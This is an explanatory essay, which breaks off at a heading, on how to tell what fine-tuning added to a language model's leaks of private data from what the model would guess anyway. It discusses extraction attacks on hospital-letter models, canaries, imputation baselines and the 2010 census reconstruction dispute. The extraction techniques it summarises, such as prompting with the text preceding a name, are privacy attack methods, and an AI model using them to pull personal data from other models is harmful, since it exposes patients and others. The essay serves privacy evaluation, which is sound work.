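# Separating what fine-tuning added from what a model would guess anyway in harm evaluations

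## Why a harmful output does not show where it came from

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters to help draft new ones. A fine-tuned model sometimes produces text that could do harm, such as a patient's name, a page of a novel or a correct answer to a question about pathogens. Evaluators want to know how much of that output the fine-tuning caused and how much the model would have produced without it. To find out, they compare the model with a baseline, and most of the difficulty is in choosing it.

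Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters. An evaluator types "The patient, Mr" and the model continues with "Lindner", a name that does appear in the letters. This might be a leak. But in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on real German discharge summaries and also got some patients' names out of models before any fine-tuning.

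### How a model arrives at a surname

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build the model in stages (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compares its probabilities with the token that comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gives that token a little more probability next time. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to favor the kinds of answers people prefer.

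Fine-tuning on hospital letters can use the same procedure as pretraining, with new text. It starts from the weights of the "base model", which is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, whether or not a developer had already trained it to chat. Each letter then changes those weights slightly. The weights keep no record of which text changed them, so nobody can inspect the model to find the letter that produced "Lindner".

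To get the probability of a whole string, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example using a much simpler model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. They calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" as 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends there. For the surname, suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Lindner" into "Lind" and "ner". The base model might give these pieces probabilities of 0.004 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.002 for the whole name. After fine-tuning, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.18.

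Products like these shrink fast. A passage of 50 tokens has a probability of only about 0.005 if each token has probability 0.9, and about 10⁻¹⁵ if each has probability 0.5. With enough tokens, the computer rounds the product to zero, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Logarithms also make comparisons easier to read. In base 10, each whole unit is a factor of ten, so the rise for "Lindner" from −2.7 to −0.7 is a factor of 100.

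Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and gives the same output each time, whereas sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

### Five places the name could have come from

The most obvious possible source is the fine-tuning data. If the output came from there, the model has memorized a record, meaning it stores information about that letter beyond what general patterns would supply, and the evaluator has extracted it. The hospital, or whoever ran the fine-tuning, is then responsible for the leak and for fixing it. The hospital can strip names from the letters before fine-tuning. It can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds noise. Szep and colleagues also tried unlearning, and training the model to prefer text with the names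 masked, but no method they tried removed the leakage entirely. Stripping names can also miss identifiers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, reviewed 200 outputs of a model fine-tuned on Yale inpatient records and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed.

Mr Lindner may instead be a local politician whose operation was reported in news stories included in the pretraining text. In that case, the model would still produce his name if the hospital removed all its letters from the fine-tuning data. The developer of the base model would be responsible, or nobody would be if the fact was properly public, and the repair would be a different base model or a filter on its outputs. Pretraining and fine-tuning can also both contribute. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes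 email addresses that were already in a model's training data but appeared in its output only after later training on text with overlapping wording. A hospital's letters could presumably have the same effect on a name they don't contain.

A third possibility is that the model guessed from general patterns. Lindner is an ordinary German surname, and the model has to produce some name after "Mr". A model's prior for an output is the probability that it would give that output from such patterns alone, without having seen the specific record. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose training text included the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?". The model may answer correctly, but it would also get the answer by doing the arithmetic. Models have priors for personal details too. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers trained models with and without planted biographies, and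 both kinds learned associations between personal attributes from the statistics of the corpus. If a prior explains "Lindner", the model did not leak his letter and deleting the letter will not help, though the hospital may still want a model that declines to name patients at all.

Researchers disagree about how much text a model can complete from patterns alone, without having seen it in training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists strings that models still completed after researchers had filtered matching text out of the training data, including a run of December dates and a list of the first US presidents with their terms of office. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) object that near-copies of such strings may have stayed in the training data. The objection seems strong for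 the list of presidents, because their dates can't be worked out from a pattern, but weak for the calendar dates, which follow a simple sequence.

The name may also have come from the prompt. Evaluators often include the part of a letter that precedes the name, which can reveal it through a wife's surname or an email address. Cooper and colleagues show the extreme case, in which the prompt supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, repeated training text and other text at equal rates. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports that models recovered emails and phone numbers mainly when the prompt contained cues to them, and hardly ever without such cues. When the name comes from the prompt, whoever put it there is responsible, and the fix is to control what text the system passes to the model, since retraining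 would not help.

The last possible source is luck. At a probability of 0.002 per draw, an evaluator who samples 1,000 times has about an 86 percent chance of seeing "Lindner" at least once. The chance is higher still if any surname in thousands of letters counts as a hit. Nobody is to blame for this, but the test needs fixing. Luck is not a serious explanation for long passages, however. Cooper and colleagues point out that the number of tries a passage takes matters relative to the number for similar text from outside the training data.

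### The model that is missing

Imagine two copies of the same base model. The hospital fine-tunes one on all its letters and the other, in the same way, on all of them except Mr Lindner's. Whatever difference then appears in how they complete the prompt is the effect of his letter:

$$\text{effect of training on } x = \text{performance on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{performance on } x \text{ without it}$$

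Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorization this way in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, usually with log probability as the measure of performance. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an earlier version that averages over many models. But the hospital has only one of the two models. Similarly, no one can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

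Researchers can sometimes build the missing model. *TRAP* (2026) split a dataset in half and fine-tuned one model on each half, so that each could serve as the model that hadn't seen the other's data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't do this for a large commercial model, because they don't know the training set or the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much even if they did. A hospital that fine-tuned a small model itself could build the comparison model much more easily.

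Other evaluators need a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what the model would have output without the training in question. Every baseline they use is a substitute for a model they don't have. The right baseline depends on which training is being tested, because leaving out one letter is a different experiment from skipping fine-tuning altogether. If evaluators compare with the base model, they will attribute to Mr Lindner's letter everything the model learned from the other letters, including which surnames are common in the district.

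Suppose the evaluator tests 100 patients and the fine-tuned model gets 30 surnames right. The ranges below are rough 95 percent intervals that assume the two scores come from separate samples of 100 names.

| Stand-in gets right | Difference | Share of the 30 hits | Plausible range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 93% | 19 to 37 |
| 15 | 15 | 50% | 4 to 26 |
| 28 | 2 | 7% | −11 to 15 |

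If the stand-in scores 2, fine-tuning explains nearly all of the hits and the hospital has a serious problem. If it scores 15, the hospital still has a problem, but about half as large as it looked from the raw score. If it scores 28, the evaluator has no good evidence that fine-tuning added anything overall. It would still be worth checking which names each model produced, because similar totals can come from different names. The two models could share only 10 hits, which would mean that fine-tuning brought out 20 new names and suppressed 18 others.

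*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes tests meant to separate generalization from harmful memorization. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests with the same aim, on a model the researchers trained from scratch on hospital records. They took 300 training patients with a depression diagnosis, gave the model just enough of each record to single the patient out, without mentioning depression, and generated 20 continuations for each. Depression appeared in 16.4 percent of the continuations, which amounts to 982 apparent disclosures if that test is run on its own. But the figure was 16.8 percent for patients with depression whom the model had never seen. For patients without the diagnosis, it was 11.0 percent in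 the training group and 12.0 percent outside it. The researchers caution that their short prompts could have missed real memorization.

Li and colleagues measured how often models reproduce 30 consecutive tokens of their source text. On hospital notes, a model with further medical training scored 15.32 percent and its baseline scored 0.10 percent, although the baseline was a smaller model, which may account for some of the gap. On abstracts from the MEDLINE database, another medical model scored 0.50 percent and its baseline 0.51 percent. The researchers suggest that the baseline's pretraining text may already have included the abstracts. A model can therefore have memorized a lot of a text even if it scores no higher than its baseline, because the memorization could have happened before the further training.

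### False positives

A member is a record that was in the training data, and any other record is a non-member. A false positive occurs when a test reports that a non-member was memorized, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members for which this happens. Zhang and colleagues treat this rate as the chance of wrongly accusing a developer. Poorly designed tests easily produce false positives. For example, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some measures flag "Good morning" as memorized.

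Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data. Using passages from after the training cutoff, they calibrated a false positive rate of 1.84 percent. Predictability alone could therefore account for about 24 percent of the apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54). When they asked for 50 tokens instead of 10, the extraction rate fell to 0.74 percent and the false positive rate to 0.04 percent.

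When members are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones. Say an evaluator checks 10,000 names, of which 100 are members, with a test that catches 60 percent of members and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. The test flags 60 members and wrongly flags 99 non-members. If the false positive rate were 0.1 percent and the test still caught 60 percent of members, only about 10 of the 70 flagged names would be wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging tests by how many members they catch at false positive rates of 0.1 percent or below.

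Failing to extract harmful information from a model also does not show that fine-tuning added none. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) could not meaningfully recover patient names and conditions with simple probes, but a better probe might have succeeded.

### What "would have guessed anyway" means for each harm

A model can guess private data from what is common in the population, such as a frequent surname or a diagnosis that one patient in eight has. The guess can hurt the person it concerns even if no record leaked. A model that was not fine-tuned on a copyrighted book might easily write a stock phrase that appears in it, but it would almost certainly not write a full page of it unless earlier training had already included the book or long quotations from it. For dangerous knowledge, by contrast, evaluators usually score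 whether an answer is correct, and a correct answer need not match any record. Blind guessing on questions with four options gets about 25 out of 100, so a score of 30 is very little evidence of knowledge. A base model may also do well from ordinary textbook biology. Or it may have learned the answers in pretraining but refuse to give them until fine-tuning removes the refusal, in which case the score jumps although the fine-tuning data taught it no biology.

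## Guessing from population patterns

The weakest baseline is the score someone would get by guessing from facts about the population, without having seen the record in question. It requires no second model, and it varies a lot with how much the guesser knows.

Suppose an evaluator gives the hospital's fine-tuned model the name, age and sex of 1,000 patients and asks for each one's main diagnosis. The model gets 470 right. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only four possible diagnoses:

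| Patients | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Hip fracture | Appendicitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 75 | 90 | 55 | 150 | 5 | 300 |
| Men over 75 | 125 | 75 | 45 | 5 | 250 |
| Women 75 or under | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Men 75 or under | 75 | 65 | 10 | 100 | 250 |
| All | 330 | 255 | 225 | 190 | 1,000 |

Someone who knows only the names of the four diagnoses can pick one at random and will be right about 250 times. This is uniform chance. Someone who also knows which diagnosis is most common can say "heart failure" every time and get 330. And someone who has the whole table can pick the most common diagnosis in each row, which gets 150 + 125 + 80 + 100 = 455. Statisticians call this last method imputation, and they normally use it to fill gaps in surveys. For a person with known attributes $v$, the imputed value is the most probable one given those attributes:

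$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t} \Pr(t \mid v)$$

So the model's 470 is nearly twice chance but only 15 patients better than a guess from age and sex, and a gap that small could easily be luck. A fair guess should use everything in the prompt, including a drug if the prompt mentions one. Stibbe and colleagues' figure for patients with depression outside the training data is a score of this kind, but the model itself makes the guesses.

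A leak can also be hard to see in the overall score. Ten patients over 75 have appendicitis, and imputation gets all ten wrong. If the model outputs "appendicitis" for eight of them and for almost no other older patient, it very probably contains information about those eight, even though they add less than one percentage point to its score.

Population guesses are much less useful for names. Even the best guess at a surname is nearly always wrong, so almost any correct name beats this baseline, including one the model learned from a news story before the hospital fine-tuned it.

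### Whether a correct guess is a leak

Differential privacy researchers have a well-known argument that applying a general fact to a person does not leak that person's record. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premiums of Mary, who smokes. Her premiums go up whether or not the study included her, so Dwork attributes the harm to the finding rather than to Mary's participation.

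The argument's first premise is that a record leaks only if including it changes what others can learn about the person. The second is that the study would have reached the same conclusion without Mary, which is plausible if it had thousands of participants. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) accept that the smoker may be worse off after the study and that others know more about him, but they deny that his information leaked.

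The first premise rules out testing for privacy violations by comparing what an attacker believes about someone before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that this test counts everything anyone learns from the data as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to a study by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, which Kenny and colleagues took as a sign that the new protection might not work for everyone. Bun and colleagues replied that the protection was working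 as intended. The prediction for a voter can change if she moves across the country or changes her name, so it reflects how names and places relate to ethnicity rather than anything on her own census form.

A correct inference can hurt someone as much as a leak. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that accurate reasoning from other people's records could disclose private information, and that differential privacy assumes this is not a violation. If a model tells an employer that a woman probably has depression, based on her prescriptions, she may lose her job whether or not her letter was in the training data.

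Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, agree that it makes no difference to the person harmed whether an inference comes from her own record or from population patterns, but they argue that it affects the remedy. She can withhold her record if the inference depends on it. If the inference depends on a pattern in everyone else's records, withholding hers achieves nothing, and the remaining options are to restrict access to the model or limit what it discloses.

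This seems right, but it doesn't settle how much to worry about the second kind of harm. Jayaraman and Evans think that depends partly on whether the pattern is already public. If only the hospital's data show that a certain mix of prescriptions points to depression, releasing the model lets outsiders make an inference they could not make before.

### Attacks that turned out to be imputation

Jayaraman and Evans tested how much of earlier attacks' success came from guessing. In these attacks, the attacker knows most of a person's record, queries a model trained on it, and tries to infer a missing attribute. A typical attack tries each possible value and keeps the one that makes the model most confident in the known outcome.

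The researchers trained small neural networks on 50,000 records at a time from two datasets, one of Texas hospital stays and one of US census responses. For ethnicity in the hospital data, always answering "not Hispanic" and imputation were each right 72 percent of the time. Three attacks were right between 58 and 64 percent of the time. The only attack that did better than both of these methods was right 74 percent of the time, and it had imputation built in. If the researchers had compared the attacks with a coin flip, all of them would have appeared to show leaks.

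Average accuracy can miss an attack that is very good at finding a few people, so the researchers also ran a harder test. The attacker had to choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data, about 28 percent of whom were Hispanic. The researchers varied how many similar records the attacker already had for learning the population's patterns. They also tried a new attack that uses the ten neurons in the network whose activity best tracks the attribute. The table gives the share of the 100 choices that were right.

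| Records the attacker already had | Imputation alone | Imputation plus the model's outputs | Imputation plus the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model added almost nothing when imputation used 5,000 records. When it used 50, imputation did slightly worse than random choice, and access to the neurons doubled its score. An evaluator who built the baseline from 50 records might report a leak of 26 percentage points that would nearly disappear with a baseline built from 5,000.

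The model did help the poorly informed attacker, but it seems to have done so by providing knowledge of the population. The researchers took about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed and the neuron attack found, removed their records from the training data and retrained. The retrained model still exposed about 23 of them. Training with differential privacy did not help either. For an attacker with 50 records, the neuron attack alone was right 47 percent of the time without differential privacy and 46 percent with it. This fits the argument about remedies, since these inferences did not depend on any one person's record.

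### A clinical language model against a list of common conditions

Lehman and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a language model a year earlier. They trained BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text, on intensive-care notes from the MIMIC-III database. The notes had no real names, so the researchers gave the patients invented names and studied the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in at least one note. They then gave the model sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ____" and ranked thousands of conditions by how well each fitted the blank.

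They scored each ranking by its AUC, which is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient does not have. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On conditions taken from billing codes, the model scored 0.614, while a single list of conditions ordered by frequency, the same for every patient, scored 0.926.

That list benefits from a few conditions that very many patients share, so Lehman and colleagues also ran the comparison using only conditions that fewer than 50 patients had. For this test, they used a model trained on artificial sentences that stated each patient's name and condition. The list still scored higher than the model, 0.794 to 0.570. They also trained a classifier on BERT's internal representations to predict whether a patient had a condition. It scored 0.917 when the input included the patient's name and 0.932 when it did not,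 so including the name did not help.

The results don't show that BERT was guessing from frequency. With the name removed from the sentence, the model's ranking of conditions had a correlation of only about 0.11 with how common they were. The AUC also averages over every patient and thousands of conditions, so it would barely change if the model had memorized one rare diagnosis for each of a dozen people.

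One of their results still lacks a population baseline. When a sentence the model freely generated contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5 percent of the time. For a standard BERT not trained on the notes, the figure was 12.2 percent. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned facts about particular patients or only which conditions are common in intensive care. Shuffling the names among the sentences and counting again might have settled it, because a rate that stayed near 23.5 percent would mean the result did not depend on which name appeared with which condition.

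### The 2010 census

The hardest case for population baselines is a dispute over the US census in which both sides compared an attack with guessing and reached opposite conclusions.

The Census Bureau publishes tables of counts for each census block, the smallest area it uses. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a one-person block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the resident is White, another that he is male and between 25 and 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic, which together give his record. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to find a set of records consistent with all the tables. An attacker could then match these records by block, sex and age to a commercial list of names and addresses, and learn each person's race and ethnicity.

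An early version of the experiment reported that 46.48 percent of the reconstructed records matched someone in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks using the national mix of ages and sexes, and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone in a simulated block 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's figure. They concluded that the method "performs little better than a roll of the dice".

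Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, say this simulation counts too many matches, because several guesses can match the same real person. Their own matching uses each real person only once, but they concede the main point about the national totals. The table shows how often each method got race and ethnicity right when the attacker used the commercial list.

| People | Reconstruction | Most common value in the block | Random guess in proportion to the block's mix |
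|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| People unlike their neighbors (defined below) | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Nationwide, the simplest guess beat the attack. No method could have done much better, because the commercial list often didn't match the census on who lived where. Even the real census records would have scored only 49.4 percent.

The second row covers people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's form, the tables would show nine White people, and anyone guessing from them would get that resident's race wrong, so a correct answer has to come from the form. By contrast, 96.7 percent of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia,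 identified as White alone in the 2020 census, so guessing that a resident there is White leaks nothing about her.

The 3.3 percent is not much evidence by itself, because the researchers chose people for whom the most common value is wrong. But the 95.4 percent is strong evidence, and so is the result when they ran the same attack on tables produced with the differential privacy system built for the 2020 census. On those tables, the attack was right for only 21.7 percent of this group, about the same as the proportional guess.

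The small blocks were already a problem for Ruggles and Van Riper's argument. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's method got all four traits right just over 20 percent of the time. They reply that the tables give ages in five-year bands and that a random pick within the right band would also succeed about 20 percent of the time, but the guesser knows the right band only because of the tables.

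Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised the separate objection that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables. Abowd and colleagues answer that when ages are grouped into bands, only one set of records fits in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can check this from the public tables alone.

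The Bureau's side has the better case on whether the tables leaked individual records, but it is less clear how much harm a leak could do. Ruggles and Van Riper say census answers are not very sensitive and much of the information is easy to find elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues say they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that the same approach could reveal whether someone's child is adopted or whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage.

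The hospital's evaluator can use the Bureau's method and score the model separately on the 545 patients whom imputation gets wrong. Beating imputation on these patients proves nothing, because they were selected for its errors. A model could get about a third of them right by avoiding the imputed diagnosis and choosing at random among the other three, but it would then miss all 455 patients whom imputation gets right. The evaluator should look for a model that scores much better than a third on the 545 and still does well on the rest.

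## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

For names, the base model is a much more demanding baseline than a population guess, because it can already get some of them right from its earlier training. The evaluator runs the same prompts on the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the same decoding and the same rule for what counts as a hit, and subtracts:

$$\Delta = \text{hit rate of the fine-tuned model} - \text{hit rate of the base model}$$

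Subtracting the base model's result can remove most of an alarming result. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to classify artificial financial documents and then extracted 3,601 names from it, but they also extracted 3,402 names from the base model, a difference of 199. Some of the documents use stock names such as "John Doe", which a model can easily guess.

Comparing models before and after fine-tuning can also reverse a ranking. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned one model on medical conversations and another on legal ones, after adding invented personal details to both. They gave each model a person's name and a summary of the problem, and checked whether the right city was among the top 50 candidates. The legal model succeeded 36 percent of the time and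 the medical model 20 percent. However, the base model already scored about 32 percent on the legal prompts, where a few cities were very common, and 12 percent on the medical ones. Fine-tuning therefore added about 4 points in the legal case and 8 in the medical case. Furukawa and Oprea left out New York and Los Angeles because the base model predicted them for nearly every prompt.

An outsider may not have access to the base model. Furukawa and Oprea's attack uses only the fine-tuned model. It compares the model's output after two prompts, one about the person and one generic, such as "The date of birth is". If a date is likely after both, it is probably just a common answer. This corrects for common answers, but it can't show which stage of training a rare answer came from.

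### Names in German discharge letters

Szep and colleagues' main test used 26,306 discharge letters written between 1996 and 2014 in the orthopedics department of a Munich university hospital. They fine-tuned models on 80 percent of the letters to write the follow-up plan, which covers matters such as wound checks and the next appointment. The letters named patients and doctors, but the researchers masked any names in the plans. The models therefore read names during fine-tuning but were never trained to write them, and the researchers tested whether the models would leak the names anyway.

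For the attack, they gave the model the 50 tokens just before a name in a letter and let it continue greedily for up to 25 tokens. They counted a hit if the continuation contained the name, allowing for small spelling differences. An enhanced version also gave the model the name's first letter. In the table, each model's name ends with its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Hits, plain attack (before → after) | Hits, enhanced attack (before → after) | Distinct names, enhanced attack (before → after) |
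|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 41 → 29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 9 → 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 24 → 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 44 → 36 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 12 → 19 |

On the enhanced attack, hits rose for four models and fell for the three largest. The biggest rise, from 25 to 91, was unstable. The researchers fine-tuned that model five times with different random seeds, and the other four runs gave 36, 29, 36 and 36 hits. The 91 hits also came from only 15 names, the same number the base model had produced. When the researchers sampled 32 continuations per prompt instead of decoding greedily, total hits rose slightly, from 815 to 849, while the number of distinct names fell from 205 to 165.

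This is thin evidence that fine-tuning exposed names from the letters, perhaps partly because of the task's design. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in a set of banking queries. Canaries are artificial records used to measure memorization. Each one had a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. The researchers sometimes left the code in the query and sometimes blanked it out, then tested every model with the code hidden.

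When the query contained the code during training, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 repetitions, the right code typically ranked no better than about 4,350th of the 10,000 possible codes (chance would put it around 5,000th). When the researchers blanked out the code in the query, the right code typically ranked first after 16 repetitions. Fine-tuning on discharge letters rewarded storing names even less, since no answer contained one. Szep and colleagues' low counts should therefore not reassure a hospital that trains a model to write whole letters, including names, from notes that omit the names.

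### Why hits can fall while the right names become more probable

Szep and colleagues also measured the probability of each token in the true names. These probabilities were clearly higher after fine-tuning, which seems hard to reconcile with the falling hit counts.

This happens because greedy decoding shows only the most probable continuation. Suppose the base model gives "Lindner" a probability of 0.20 and every alternative less, so it outputs "Lindner" and scores a hit. After fine-tuning, "Lindner" has a probability of 0.35, but a placeholder for a masked name has 0.45. The model now outputs the placeholder, so the hit disappears even though the name is nearly twice as probable as before. Something like this probably happened with the discharge letters, because the follow-up plans contained placeholders wherever the researchers had masked an identifier. Placeholders in the smallest Llama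 model's output rose from 1,788 to 4,507 after fine-tuning.

Log probabilities show changes that hit counts miss, which is why some tests of whether a record was in the training data also subtract the base model's log probability. But a higher probability doesn't prove memorization. A model can get better at predicting "ner" after "Lind" just from training on more German surnames, which would raise the average log probability per token without revealing which patient the letter is about.

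The results for other identifiers differed from those for names. Across all types, plain-attack hits on the smallest Llama model fell from 2,148 to 1,378 after fine-tuning, almost entirely because postal-code hits fell from 775 to 30. Those 775 hits involved only 19 different codes, so the base model was repeating the same few. Szep and colleagues think fine-tuning suppressed such generic guesses by pulling the model toward the style of the clinical text. Judging by the total alone, one could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

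They put dates in the same category, but the number of hits on dates barely rose, from 1,339 to 1,342. A model can often copy a date or work it out from the text before it. In a sample letter the researchers print, the return visit and the tumor conference fall on the same day, and two consecutive sentences give the date. Such clues, which surnames rarely come with, help the model equally before and after fine-tuning.

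### Counting any name in the dataset

The researchers also used a looser count, called cross-memorization, which records a hit when the output contains any name in the dataset, even if the prompt came from someone else's letter. This could catch real leaks, since a model might put one patient's name into another patient's letter. It also produces very large counts, such as 46,186 for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning, when it was prompted to recover text it had seen in training.

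The base model, which had never trained on these private letters, produced 45,637 hits with the same prompt. About 99 percent of the total can therefore be explained without a leak from fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues take the high counts as a sign that their plain attack underestimates memorization. More likely, the instruction led both models to repeat the prompt, including any names in it, or to produce common names that match someone in a large dataset.

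Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for copying by replacing the code in the prompt with a different one. The models that had learned to copy always gave the replacement. An evaluator could swap the names in the letters in the same way and check whether the output changes to match.

The looser count is also unstable. With the plain attack, it ranged from 376 to 2,925 across the five fine-tuning runs, and the base model's count of 1,940 is well within that range. The looser count is not a reliable measure of how many names leaked, though it can help identify rare full names that deserve a closer look. This also weakens the paper's finding that how often a name occurs in the letters is a poor predictor of whether the model memorizes it. That finding is based on the looser count, so the weak relationship may have little to do with memorization.

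### Records the base model already knew

If the base model had already learned Mr Lindner's name from the news, both models may complete it every time, so subtracting one rate from the other gives zero. That is the right answer if the hospital wants to know what fine-tuning added, but it doesn't mean the model is safe to release. Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to reproduce text from earlier training, and the subtraction then makes that text look as if it came from the new data.

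Furukawa and Oprea make this objection to experiments that fine-tune models on public collections of emails, which the base model may already have seen. They used invented details for this reason. A hospital testing real letters can't do that, but it can report separately on names that the base model already produces, especially doctors' names, which are often on public websites.

Excluding passages that the base model can already reproduce word for word doesn't fully solve the problem. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) did this in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Up to 27 percent of the passages that models then memorized, depending on the model and the kind of text, had been very easy for the base model to predict, and it had already come close to reproducing many of them. If the base model gets 49 of a passage's 50 tokens right, the passage stays in the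 test, and fine-tuning is credited with the whole passage when it supplies the remaining token.

### Learning the style of the letters

Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score overstates leakage, because fine-tuning also teaches the model what the letters are like in general. That general knowledge helps it guess even about patients whose letters it never saw.

Some of the gain Furukawa and Oprea found for email addresses may come from learning the addresses' format. Given only a person's name, their medical model had the right address among its top 50 candidates 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for the base model. Email addresses often contain the person's name, so a model that has learned how the invented addresses are built could also guess better for an invented person it never trained on. Their main results compare the medical model only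 with its base model, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the format.

The remedy is to hold some letters back. Before fine-tuning, the hospital randomly picks letters to keep out of the training data, and afterwards it runs the same before-and-after test on both groups. Let $m$ be the improvement that comes from memorizing the trained letters. Let $s$ be the improvement on those letters from learning the general style, and $s'$ the improvement on the held-out letters from the same cause. Then

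$$\text{change on trained letters} = s + m$$

$$\text{change on held-out letters} = s'$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$m + (s - s')$$

If the style helps equally with both groups, $s$ and $s'$ cancel and only memorization remains. Here is an invented example with 1,000 names in each group:

| Letters | Hits before | Hits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 30 | 90 | +60 |
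| Held out | 25 | 60 | +35 |
| Difference | 5 | 30 | **+25** |

Of the 90 hits on trained letters, the base model accounts for 30, the style of the letters for about 35, and memorization for about 25. Comparing with the base model alone would have counted 60 names as leaked.

Economists call this calculation difference in differences. Lesci and colleagues introduced it to the study of memorization, using models saved at regular points during pretraining. They measured how much better a model predicted passages after training on them, then subtracted the change in its predictions of held-out passages over the same period. In the larger models, some of the improvement lasted long after training on a passage, but the smallest model they tested showed no lasting memorization.

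They also point out that ordinary extraction counts use no baseline, which amounts to assuming that the model would have scored zero without the training. That assumption may be fine for a long, unusual passage, but it is a bad one for a surname.

### The assumption behind the double difference

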